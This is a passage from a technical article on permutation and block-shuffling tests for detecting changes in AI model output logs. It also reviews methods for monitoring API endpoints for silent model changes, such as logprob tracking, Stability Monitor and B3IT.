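| 5 | 24 | $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 12 | 479,001,600 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
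| 15 | 8 | 40,320 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 6 | 720 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Short blocks leave too many false alarms because shuffling breaks the correlation wherever two blocks meet. The variance inflation is 2.2 with blocks of five entries and 2.8 with blocks of 20, compared with 3 for a long series. At one fixed split in a long log, this shortfall alone would give false-alarm rates of about 9% with blocks of five and 6% with blocks of 20.

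Long blocks reduce power because shuffling them keeps large pieces of the shift intact, which raises the threshold the shift has to exceed. Kirch's proof shows that a shift of size $d$ in the middle of the series adds about $Kd^2/4$ to the variance per entry in the shuffled copies, where $K$ is the block length. In Song's experiment, the shift adds 0.9 for blocks of five and 3.6 for blocks of 20, while the noise contributes 2.8.

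Shuffling single outputs made the test look more powerful than it was. At the true split, Song's shift is only about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the score, so a correctly calibrated scan would also miss many shifts of that size.

### Why six blocks are too few

Six blocks, three of them before the change, can be arranged in 720 orders. In 72 of these, the three earlier blocks fill either the first or the second half of the series, so the score at the middle split is the same as in the original order. If the strongest split in the original order is the true one, the p-value over all 720 orders is therefore at least 72/720, or 0.1. A larger shift makes this more likely, so a test at any significance level below 0.1 is almost certain to miss a very large shift.

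In general, if a large change falls between two blocks and $k$ of the $L$ blocks come before it, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{L}{k}}$$

With eight blocks and a change in the middle, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, which is low enough for a 5% test. If only one block comes after the change, the test needs 40 blocks. If the change falls inside a block, the p-value can go lower, because shuffles reproduce the original pattern only when the mixed block returns to one particular place.

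This limit helps to explain why Kirch and Song appear to disagree about block length. Kirch advises choosing longer blocks when in doubt, because they lowered power only slightly in her simulations. Her shortest series had 80 entries and blocks of up to ten, which left at least eight blocks. With eight blocks, many shuffles gave the same maximum, but this did not noticeably harm the test. Song's results show that this advice fails when too few blocks remain.

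Kirch found that block permutation worked poorly for scores from a scan that uses only a short moving window, perhaps 5% or 10% of the series. If the blocks are as long as the window, many shuffled copies contain the same extreme stretch, so their maximum scores hardly differ.

### Circular blocks with a random start

With fixed blocks, the cuts always fall in the same places. Chen varies them by treating the series as a ring:

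1. Choose one of the $n$ entries at random as the starting point, and move everything before it to the end of the series.
2. Cut the resulting series into blocks of the chosen length. The last block may be shorter.
3. Put the blocks in random order.

Each entry is then equally likely to land in any position. However, the ring artificially makes the newest and oldest answers neighbors, and a block that contains both can mix answers from before and after a change.

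Shuffling blocks of five points corrected the excess false alarms that single shuffling had produced in Chen's series of 200 points with an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.1. It reduced power only slightly. With independent data, the edge-count scan detected 79.1% of shifts under single shuffling and 77.9% under circular blocks. With autocorrelated data, it detected 77.5% under circular blocks. These results are compatible with Song's because Chen's series had much weaker dependence and contained 40 blocks.

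To choose the block length, Chen computes the scan's maximum for blocks of one entry, two entries and so on, and stops at the first length where adding one more entry lowers the maximum by less than 1%. For three series of 1,000 points with coefficients of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, this gave lengths of 2, 6 and 8. The rule works because Chen standardizes the edge count by its mean and variance over block shuffles, which makes the original series' score depend on the block length. A CUSUM score does not depend on block length, so an analyst who uses CUSUM could instead look for the length at which the threshold stops rising.

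Circular shuffles lack the group property behind the exact false-alarm guarantee. With six entries in blocks of two, starting from the second entry, one possible shuffle gives the order 4, 5, 2, 3, 6, 1. Applying the same rearrangement again gives 3, 6, 5, 2, 1, 4, in which no entry is followed by the one that originally came next. A single circular shuffle could not produce this order, because it keeps the two entries of each block together and in their original order. Support for this method therefore comes from simulations and large-sample approximations, even when the data are independent.

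### Whole sessions

Fixed blocks can split a conversation. If most of the dependence comes from users who ask several related questions, the natural unit to shuffle is the *session*, meaning all the answers in one conversation or automated job. Song describes the same approach for patients who arrive one after another, each with a series of measurements. To test for a change between patients, the analyst shuffles whole patient records and keeps the measurements within each in order.

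In the duplicated log of refusals, each session consists of an entry and its copy. Shuffling the eight pairs gives the same 70 arrangements as the original eight-day record, with every score doubled. Sixteen arrangements score at least as high as the observed log, so $p = 16/70 \approx 0.229$, the same as before the duplication.

Shuffling sessions usually loses less statistical power than shuffling blocks because sessions are short. A log of 10,000 answers, with about three per session, has more than 3,000 sessions to shuffle but only 100 blocks of 100 answers.

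Sessions overlap because many people use a model at once. The analyst can sort the sessions by starting time and list all the outputs from one before starting the next. A change that happens while sessions are open then falls inside several of them, which makes its estimated date less precise. Shuffling whole sessions also can't test whether answers get worse during a long conversation, because it never changes the order within a session.

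Sessions can fail to be exchangeable in several ways:

- The same person may come back every morning with the same kind of question, which makes separate sessions resemble each other.
- A news story can affect hundreds of unrelated sessions on one day.
- Sessions may get longer over the months. If the analyst reduces each session to its average grade, the averages become less variable as sessions grow, and a scan that responds to changes in spread can report a change even if the grades of individual answers are as good as ever. Song gives the general form of this problem, in which the number of measurements behind each estimate varies over time.

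Shuffling all of a customer's answers as one unit would deal with returning users, but it works only if customers are active for just part of the log. A customer who is active throughout has answers on both sides of every split, and moving them as one unit would scramble the dates of other customers' answers.

### Whole weeks and matched hours

When outputs follow a weekly cycle, the blocks should match calendar weeks. If each block runs from Monday to Sunday, every shuffled copy keeps the original pattern of five weekdays followed by a weekend. Other lengths break this pattern. A ten-day block, for example, contains two, three or four weekend days, depending on where it starts. Kang and Seo point out that such a cycle makes blocks unequal even if outputs are not correlated across block boundaries.

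Shuffling weeks assumes that the weeks are exchangeable, and a typical log covers few of them. Twelve weeks are enough to detect a change in the middle, where the smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002. But if a provider updates the model at the start of the twelfth week, the changed week lands first or last in one sixth of all orders, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.167, however large the change.

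The alternative is to swap only matching hours. The score from 9 a.m. on one Monday can be swapped with the score from 9 a.m. on another Monday, but not with one from a Sunday night. This preserves the average pattern of the week and still allows very many orders. Some software for permutation tests supports such restrictions. In PALM, the user defines *exchangeability blocks* by giving each observation a number, and the program shuffles only observations with the same number. Seven observations numbered 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 have 144 orders instead of 5,040. The name is confusing because PALM shuffles observations within these "blocks", whereas block permutation keeps the members of each block together.

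Swapping scores only between matched hours prevents false alarms caused by the weekly pattern, but not those caused by correlation between neighboring hours. A swap can put Monday's 9 a.m. score from week three next to Monday's 10 a.m. score from week seven, so the shuffled data lose that correlation. If hourly deviations from the weekly pattern have a lag-one autocorrelation of $\phi = 0.5$, a 5% test at one fixed split again has a false-alarm rate of 26%.

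Swapping whole matched days is a good compromise. Each Monday is swapped only with other Mondays, and its 24 hours stay in order. This removes only the correlation across midnight, so at $\phi = 0.5$ the shuffled copies keep about 94% of the variance inflation. The method can also detect a change confined to the last of twelve weeks. A shuffle reproduces the original pattern only if all seven changed days land in the same week, and they all return to the last week in only one of about 36 million orders.

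Kang and Seo tested a related restriction on hourly weather records. At randomly drawn dates, where few real changes should occur, their test flagged a change 9.7% of the time. When they shuffled only within seasons, the rate fell to 5.4%. A developer could measure the false-alarm rate on a model's own outputs by running the same check on an old log from a period with no known updates.

Shuffling weeks, matched days or matched hours does not correct for a trend in the traffic. If programmers make up a larger share of a product's users every month, the twelfth week differs from the first even if the model has not changed. None of these units are then exchangeable, and a scan will correctly find that the log changed. If the requests are labeled by category, shuffling within each category can remove the part of the trend that comes from the changing mix of categories.

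Correlation that fades very slowly is also a problem. Suppose entries $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.5/\sqrt{k}$. This inflates the variance of an average by a factor of about 13 for 100 entries and about 133 for 10,000, and the factor keeps growing with the length of the log. Shuffling blocks of 100 preserves only the factor of about 13. Chen restricts the circular method to local dependence and leaves long-range dependence for future work.

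### Correcting the score instead of the shuffle

Another group of repairs changes the score so that dependence no longer distorts the comparison. *Studentizing* a score means dividing it by an estimate of its standard deviation. For a CUSUM, the relevant quantity is the *long-run variance*, the variance of one entry plus twice the covariances at all distances. A common estimate gives less weight to longer distances:

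$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat R(0) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\Lambda}\left(1 - \frac{k}{\Lambda}\right)\hat R(k)$$

Here $\hat R(k)$ is the estimated covariance between entries $k$ steps apart, and $\Lambda$ is a cutoff. In a long series with $\phi = 0.5$ and variance 1, the estimate is close to 3. In a shuffled copy it is close to 1, because shuffling removes the correlation. Dividing each series' score by its own $\hat\sigma$ makes the original and the copies comparable again, even though the shuffles move single entries. The analyst must recompute $\hat\sigma$ for every copy, since dividing all the scores by one number would not change the p-value.

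Romano and Tirlea show what the correction does in the Mann–Kendall trend test. After scaling by $\sqrt n$, the test's score has a variance of about 4/9 across shuffled copies, whatever the data. In a stationary series with weak dependence, its actual variance approaches

$$\frac49 + \frac83\sum_{k\ge1}\operatorname{Cov}(V_1, V_{1+k})$$

where $V_i$ expresses an entry's position in the distribution on a scale from −1 to 1. The extra term is zero for independent data. Dividing by an estimate that includes it brings the false-alarm rate close to 5% in long series. Romano and Tirlea proved a similar result for their test of correlation between neighbors, and *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* extends the approach to fitted trends. None of these results covers the maximum over many splits, so applying the correction to a change-point scan needs its own proof or at least its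 own simulations.

The estimate can be poor in a short series. Kirch simulated a change-point test that used it with a theoretical threshold instead of shuffled copies. With 80 entries and $\phi = 0.5$, the test's false-alarm rate was 20% instead of the intended 10%. A real change can also inflate the estimate, so Kirch subtracted separate averages before and after the strongest split.

*Self-normalization* avoids estimating the long-run variance. It divides the squared difference at each split by a measure of how much the running totals fluctuate within the two parts. Both quantities scale with the long-run variance, so it cancels in the ratio. The threshold comes from a known limiting distribution rather than from shuffling. Song describes a scan of this kind for data such as matrices. The scan works if the dependence is weak and the series is long.

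### Shuffling what a model of the series leaves unexplained

An analyst can also model the dependence and shuffle the rest. According to VanderDoes and Chenouri, the residuals of a well-fitting time-series model are approximately exchangeable and can generate artificial comparison series. For a first-order autoregressive series, measured as deviations from its average, the steps are:

1. Estimate $\phi$ from the log.
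2. Compute the residuals $\hat\varepsilon_t = X_t - \hat\phi X_{t-1}$, the part of each entry that the previous one does not predict.
3. Shuffle the residuals.
4. Build a new series from them with $X^*_t = \hat\phi X^*_{t-1} + \hat\varepsilon^*_t$, and scan it.

If the model is right, the rebuilt series has the right correlation at every distance. There are also nearly as many units to shuffle as entries, which makes the method attractive for short logs. But the model has to suit the data. An autoregressive model of refusal flags would produce values such as 0.37, so flags need a model that produces only zeros and ones.

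A real change also inflates the estimate of $\phi$. In a long series of independent entries, a shift of two standard deviations in the middle produces an estimated $\phi$ of about 0.5. The rebuilt series then vary much more than they should, which makes the shift harder to detect. Fitting separate averages on either side of the strongest split reduces this problem, but it can make an unchanged series look steadier than it is, because the averages at the strongest split differ by a large amount even when nothing has changed.

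### Exact guarantees and long-log guarantees

Some of these methods keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in a log of any length, provided the units they shuffle are exchangeable. With the others, the rate only approaches 5% as the log grows.

| Repair | Exact at any length if | Approximately valid in long logs if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks | Blocks are exchangeable | Correlation fades quickly and blocks lengthen with the log |
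| Whole sessions | Sessions are exchangeable | No general result |
| Matched days | Days with the same name can trade places freely | Little correlation crosses midnight |
| Studentized score, single shuffling | Single entries are exchangeable | Correlation fades quickly; proved for trend and autocorrelation tests |
| Self-normalized scan | No exact guarantee | Correlation fades quickly |
| Residuals | No exact guarantee | The fitted model is right |

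Consecutive blocks of an autocorrelated series are never perfectly exchangeable, because the end of one block resembles the start of the next. Block permutation therefore relies on its guarantee for long logs when the entries are autocorrelated. If single entries are exchangeable, blocks of a length fixed in advance are too, so using blocks unnecessarily only reduces the test's power.

Kirch proved the long-log guarantee for changes in the average of a broad class of series. As the log gets longer, both the length and the number of blocks must grow, and the length can grow no faster than the number. For a log of 10,000 entries, this suggests blocks of at most about 100 entries, though the theorem does not give an exact limit. Under further conditions, the shuffled copies give the right threshold even if the log contains a change, so the test can detect changes in long logs.

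Such a guarantee does not give the log length needed. Song distinguishes results that hold for each fixed process from results that hold for a class of processes at once. Under a result of the first kind, a series with $\phi = 0.99$ may need a far longer log than one with $\phi = 0.5$, and no single length has to be enough for every $\phi$ below 1.

### Letting the log choose its own test

An analyst seldom knows in advance whether a log needs to be shuffled in blocks. Kang and Seo automate the decision in DOMIC, their September 2026 detector for pairs of variables. Their diagnostic replaces each variable's values with ranks and computes five measures of dependence over time. For each variable, one measures correlation between nearby ranks, and another does the same for squared deviations to detect alternating calm and erratic periods. The fifth measures correlation between one variable's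 past and the other's present.

The procedure compares each measure with its values in 199 shuffled copies and applies the Bonferroni correction. If no measure is significant, it shuffles single time points. Otherwise, it shuffles blocks five times as long as the largest *integrated autocorrelation time*. In a long autoregressive series, the integrated autocorrelation time equals the variance inflation, so $\phi = 0.6$ gives an inflation of 4 and blocks of 20. At $\phi = 0.5$ the rule would give blocks of 15, the length at which Song measured a false-alarm rate of 5.5%.

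The diagnostic was nearly always correct in simulations. It selected blocks for every autoregressive series and for 96.5% of series with calm and erratic spells, but for only 1% of independent series. Shuffling blocks lowered the false-alarm rate from 24.5% to about 5%, but it also greatly reduced the test's power. In autoregressive series of 600 entries, the block test detected a moderate change 7.0% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. It detected a stronger change 19% to 22% of the time.

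The exact guarantee also no longer holds when the analyst chooses the method from the same log, because the units must be fixed beforehand. Kang and Seo do not prove what the false-alarm rate is after this choice. In three simulated settings without a change, the full procedure's false-alarm rate was 4.3% to 5.5%. In a fourth, it was 9.0%, compared with 6.5% for blocks of either fixed length. The standard error was two percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, estimating the block length probably caused it, since the diagnostic chose blocks for all the autoregressive series.

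Trying several block lengths and reporting the best result makes false alarms more likely. With Song's four lengths, the chance of at least one false alarm is at least 10.4%, because blocks of five alone produce false alarms at that rate.

Choosing the block length from the estimated autocorrelation time can also reduce power, because a real shift raises that estimate and so makes the blocks longer. A large enough shift could leave too few blocks for any result to be significant.

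The simplest way to avoid these problems is to choose the units from older data. A developer can estimate the block length from last quarter's log and record it before testing this quarter's. Following Kang and Seo's logic, the developer can also check the choice directly by comparing the correlation between successive block averages with the same correlation after shuffling the blocks. This is an exact test of whether the blocks are exchangeable, although with few blocks it will miss many violations.

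### Slow drift in a short log

A log's rough minimum length is eight blocks, each with five times as many entries as the variance inflation factor. For hourly scores, that is 120 entries (five days) at $\phi = 0.5$, 760 entries (about a month) at $\phi = 0.9$, and 7,960 entries (eleven months) at $\phi = 0.99$. At these lengths, the test can detect a large change in the middle of the log, but good power for a moderate change requires a longer log.

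A shorter log may not be enough to distinguish strong autocorrelation from slow drift. At $\phi = 0.99$, hourly scores 100 hours apart still have a correlation of 0.37. The scores can climb steadily for a week and then return to the same average over the next month. A model that is slowly getting worse could produce the same week of scores.

The test's result can then depend on how the developer shuffles the outputs. The test detects a change when the developer shuffles single outputs or short blocks, but not long blocks, because the climb then counts as ordinary variation. A longer log can resolve the disagreement by showing whether the climb reverses or continues. If user traffic causes the slow variation, the developer can also remove it by measuring the model's answers to fixed prompts.

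## Testing scheduled probe answers instead of user traffic

A probe series, which holds answers to fixed prompts sent on a schedule, is closer to exchangeable than a production log because it avoids much of the dependence that users cause. The mix of requests can't drift when a news story breaks or a new group of customers signs up, because the prompts are fixed. Each prompt goes out as a separate request with no earlier conversation, so one bad answer can't lead to another. The analyst compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that a geography question and a request for a poem get very different answers.

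The server can still make probe answers dependent. Answers to one prompt are exchangeable if the load, hardware and routing behind the endpoint stay the same or vary at random from one request to the next. If one of these stays the same for hours or days and then changes, answers from the same hour can be more alike than answers from other times. Probes also can't reveal a change that affects only other kinds of request.

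Scheduled probes also make the test simpler. A developer can compare two batches from known times by shuffling the answers between them, without searching for a split.

### Comparing two batches

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed an early test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). To check whether companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models serve them unaltered, they compared each endpoint's answers with answers from the published weights. The same test can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Its score is the maximum mean discrepancy, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The kernel is zero for answers to different prompts, so only pairs of answers to the same prompt contribute to the score.

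With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints. Gao and colleagues ran the test on ten samples from each endpoint, each at the 1% level, and flagged the endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis.

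Gao and colleagues had the original weights, so they could generate any number of batches from the unchanged model and set the threshold from 1,000 simulated comparisons. Someone monitoring a closed model can't do this, because the earlier version may no longer exist. The alternative is to shuffle the answers already collected, though Gao and colleagues note that this may reduce the test's power.

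### One token and its log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper probe for APIs that return log probabilities. Their method, *logprob tracking*, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The API returns the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. For each token $i$, the analyst averages the log probability over all requests in the first batch, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The score is the average absolute difference:

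$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first batch and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so $S = 0.2$. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list. The permutation test shuffles whole replies, which keeps each reply's log probabilities together. Its p-value is the share of shuffles with a score at least as large as the original. The p-value can be zero because the test doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator.

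To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. Some versions were trained further on 1 to 512 examples, and others had some of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. They compared ten replies from the original model with ten from an altered version, and also compared the original with itself.

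The results are reported as the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the probability that a comparison of the original with an altered version scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. The area is 0.5 if the score does no better than chance and 1 if it always separates the two kinds of comparison.

| Method | Area under the curve | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
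| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The 95% intervals of the first two methods overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in sensitivity. The low figure for Gao and colleagues' test is consistent with its earlier power of 77.4%, because TinyChange includes much smaller changes, down to a single training step.

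These figures don't measure the permutation test's false-alarm rate. The area under the curve depends only on the ranking of the scores, and Chauvin and colleagues computed it directly from the scores, without p-values. Their laboratory setup was also easier than a live service. To imitate other users, they mixed their 16 candidate prompts with 48 random ones each time, so the traffic varied in content but not in volume.

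### A different rule for live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they computed $S$ for two adjacent windows of 24 replies. They used thresholds on $S$, rather than the permutation p-value, to decide what counted as a change. $S$ had to exceed its running average by at least 12 standard deviations, with the average and standard deviation both computed over 100 values, and it had to be above 1.0. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

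The rule flagged 37 changes at 29 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. The rule flagged no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

One reason to avoid the p-value is the number of tests. Monitoring across all the endpoints totals 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce nearly 19,000 false alarms, even if the replies were exchangeable and no model ever changed. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.00000013, which takes at least 7.5 million shuffles per comparison.

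A shift can also be statistically significant but far too small for any user to notice, because a permutation test can detect tiny shifts when the log probabilities barely fluctuate. The minimum of 1.0 excludes such shifts.

The comparison with the endpoint's own history has more to do with exchangeability. Chauvin and colleagues say they added it to avoid false alarms on endpoints with high variance. Shuffling already accounts for independent noise between replies, because noisy replies also produce large differences in the shuffled copies, but it doesn't account for slower variation. Suppose a provider moves an endpoint between two groups of servers every few days, and the log probabilities differ slightly between the groups. Replies within each 24-hour window vary little, so the permutation test reports a change at every move. The running standard deviation includes earlier moves, so another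 move doesn't trigger the historical rule.

None of this proves that the permutation null failed on live endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues don't report how often the permutation test would have rejected, and they may have chosen the stricter rule only because of the number of comparisons. But the well-known laboratory and field results of logprob tracking don't depend on its permutation test, so they aren't evidence that shuffling single replies controls false alarms in practice.

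The accuracy of the stricter rule is also unknown. The team asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Fingerprints of 800 requests

Stability Monitor, a system Leshin and colleagues described in March 2026, uses permutation p-values on live endpoints. It needs only the text of the answers. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. The embeddings of the answers form a *fingerprint*, which the system compares with a baseline using the summed energy distance.

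The test shuffles answers only within prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, each with four answers in the baseline and four in the new fingerprint. Shuffling within prompts allows $70 \times 70 = 4{,}900$ divisions. Shuffling all 16 answers together would allow 12,870, but the additional divisions would all put more answers to the first prompt in one fingerprint than in the other. They are not fair comparisons because the schedule makes that imbalance impossible in the real data.

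Stability Monitor accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints rather than raising an alarm on one small p-value. Once it declares a change, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a new fingerprint every hour. They switched to another model family, upgraded the version, changed the serving software, quantized the weights and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, one change at a time. The system detected each of the first four changes at the next fingerprint. Detecting the temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, probably because a slightly lower temperature makes likely answers a little more likely without introducing new ones. The system declared exactly one change per experiment, so it raised no false alarms. However, the experiments were short, and the endpoints probably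 didn't have the changing load of a commercial service.

The live results are mixed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is good evidence that the system can detect a real change without access to the provider's records. The near-constant alarms at DeepInfra a month earlier are harder to interpret, because the company probably did not deliberately change the model every few hours.

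### When answers differ from one sampling time to the next

A simple model shows how an endpoint like DeepInfra's could cause so many alarms. Suppose each answer's score is the sum of a fixed average, a *time effect* shared by all answers from the same sampling time, and independent noise. The time effect has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and might come from the load or the group of servers in use. The noise has variance $\sigma_w^2$. If the developer collects $m$ answers at each of two times, the difference between the two averages has variance

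$$2\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Shuffling single answers mixes the two times, so the difference in the shuffled copies has a variance of only about $2\sigma_w^2/m$ when the time effect is small. The real variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + m\,\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2}$$

Suppose the time effect has just 1% of the variance of the noise. The false-alarm rate of a 5% test then depends heavily on the number of answers:

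| Answers at each time | Variance factor | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 6% |
| 100 | 2 | 17% |
| 800 | 9 | 51% |

Collecting more answers at each time makes the test worse, because it averages out the noise but leaves the time effect. The table describes a single average rather than the energy distance over many prompts, so it doesn't give Stability Monitor's false-alarm rate. But Stability Monitor can have the same problem. If every fingerprint records a slightly different state of the servers, choosing a new baseline after each alarm doesn't help, because the next fingerprint will differ from that baseline too.

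Whether these are false alarms depends on what the test is meant to detect. If answers collected together are independent of each other, shuffling them between the two sampling times is a valid test of whether the endpoint behaved identically at both, and DeepInfra's probably didn't. But a developer usually wants to know whether the endpoint has moved outside its normal range, and two sampling times can't show how wide that range is.

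She could instead treat each fingerprint as one unit and shuffle whole fingerprints. One fingerprint before the suspected change and one after give only two arrangements, which is too few for a useful test. Four before and four after are enough for a test at the 5% level, as with eight blocks, but they require 6,400 requests. The fingerprints must also be far enough apart in time for their time effects to be independent.

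Spreading the requests out is cheaper. If she collects 800 answers in 80 batches of ten, each with its own time effect, the false-alarm rate in the example falls from 51% to about 6%, even if she shuffles single answers. At one batch an hour this takes more than three days, so she learns of a change later. Logprob tracking spreads its requests out the most, collecting one reply per hour in each window. This protects it from conditions that last less than an hour, but not from ones that last for days.

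Comparing two endpoints is easier than comparing one endpoint with its past, because the developer can alternate requests between the two endpoints and so sample both at the same times of day.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, when auditing relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their test sends five prompts that each ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. It compares 50 answers per prompt with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. For each prompt, it uses a chi-squared test, which is a fast approximation to shuffling the answers between the two endpoints.

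Miao and colleagues point out that requests can share routing or serving conditions, which would make the five p-values dependent, so they combine the p-values with a method that tolerates such dependence. But they still compute each p-value as if the 50 answers to its prompt were independent. If a shared condition makes those p-values too small, the combined one will be too small as well.

Their results suggest that this did little harm. They checked four well-known models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by having each of 16 models answer under the checked model's name. Averaged over the 16, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Only one of the 16 was the correct model, so even if every error was a false alarm, the false-alarm rate was below $16 \times 0.5\% = 8\%$. The time effects may have been small relative to the noise because the answers were short and chosen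 from a list, with only 50 per prompt.

### Pairing answers to the same question

Benchmark questions need a different version of the test, because some are far harder than others and each may have only one answer before the change and one after. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) treats the two answers to each question as a pair. If the model is as good as before, a question whose grade changed is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Let $b$ be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. Under the null hypothesis, $b$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin. Testing whether $b$ is too large for that distribution is a one-sided version of *McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947.

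In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues lowered the precision of part of a Llama model's computation to 8 bits and asked both versions 25,282 questions. The change turned 1,241 right answers wrong and 1,042 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. Comparing the answers question by question gave a p-value of 0.000017. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have given about 0.04, because the variation between easy and hard questions would have counted as noise.

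A permutation test can be used for scores other than right or wrong. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score on question $i$ before the change minus the score after it. If the two versions' answers have the same distribution, their labels are interchangeable on every question, and swapping them only reverses the sign of $\Delta_i$. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the original. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by the number of random repetitions plus 1.

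The test is more powerful when it uses full scores instead of right-or-wrong grades. When Kübler and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with reference answers, the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for a 4-bit model. Converting the same scores to right or wrong raised the p-value to 0.042.

If a question has several answers in each period, the analyst has to average them before flipping signs. Counting them separately would repeat the error of the duplicated refusal log. For example, if 12 questions got worse and six got better, counting ten identical temperature-zero runs of each question separately would lower the p-value from 0.12 to about five in a million.

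Pairing assumes that the answers to different questions change independently, though the questions don't need to be similar. A server fault during the second run could make many answers worse at once. The test would then correctly detect that the second run was worse, but the developer could wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

Ordinary rounding differences don't seem to cause this problem. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model four times, once with the same setup and three times with different software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the grades changed, about equally in both directions. In the rerun with the same setup, 163 answers got worse and 168 got better. The test flagged none of the four runs.

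The most informative probes are questions the model could easily get right or wrong. Questions whose grades never change add queries but no evidence. In ten runs of the same Llama model with some added randomness, 5,604 of 12,032 questions received the same grade every time. After Kübler and colleagues removed such questions, the remaining set still contained 1,662 of the 1,864 grade changes that the 8-bit computation had caused.

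### Prompts where two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* takes this idea to its limit with a method called B3IT. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two top-scoring tokens are almost exactly tied. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by $\delta$, and no other token comes close, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

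At a tie, $\delta = 0$ and each token has a probability of one half. If an update raises the first token's score by 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, which would take a very large number of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. For an ordinary prompt with a clear winner, a low temperature hides a small update, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

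Finding border inputs does not require access to the model's internals. B3IT sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints. It then records 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and each later check needs only three answers per input. On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an area under the curve of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

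The method comes with a false-alarm guarantee that involves no shuffling. It assumes that an unchanged model picks independently and with equal probability among $k$ tied tokens. The basic rule reports a change if either set of answers contains a token that the other lacks. With $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

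With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, a border input has a 25% chance of raising a false alarm, almost entirely because the three new answers may be identical. With five such inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 76%. Collecting ten new answers per input would reduce that chance to about 1%.

B3IT's live monitoring therefore computed the *total variation distance* for each border input, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token, and averaged it over the inputs. It reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. If an unchanged model splits evenly between two tokens, the average distance with three new answers is 0.25, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce this pattern.

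The rule is probably better at detecting a replaced model than a small update. A replacement may produce entirely new tokens, which raises the distance toward 1. After a small update, the model often produces only one of its two usual tokens. The distance is then close to 0.5, which can fall on either side of the threshold.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the rule found eight changes. A public changelog confirms one. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. A similar announcement may explain two more.

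The assumption of independent answers is weakest at temperature zero, where answers to a border input vary largely because of rounding that depends on server load. Requests sent in the same busy hour may therefore tend to return the same token. Chauvin also reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, though he is not sure why.

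Requiring four days of agreement keeps B3IT from reporting variation that lasts only hours. But the system also can't report a change until four days after it happens, and it misses any fault the provider fixes sooner.

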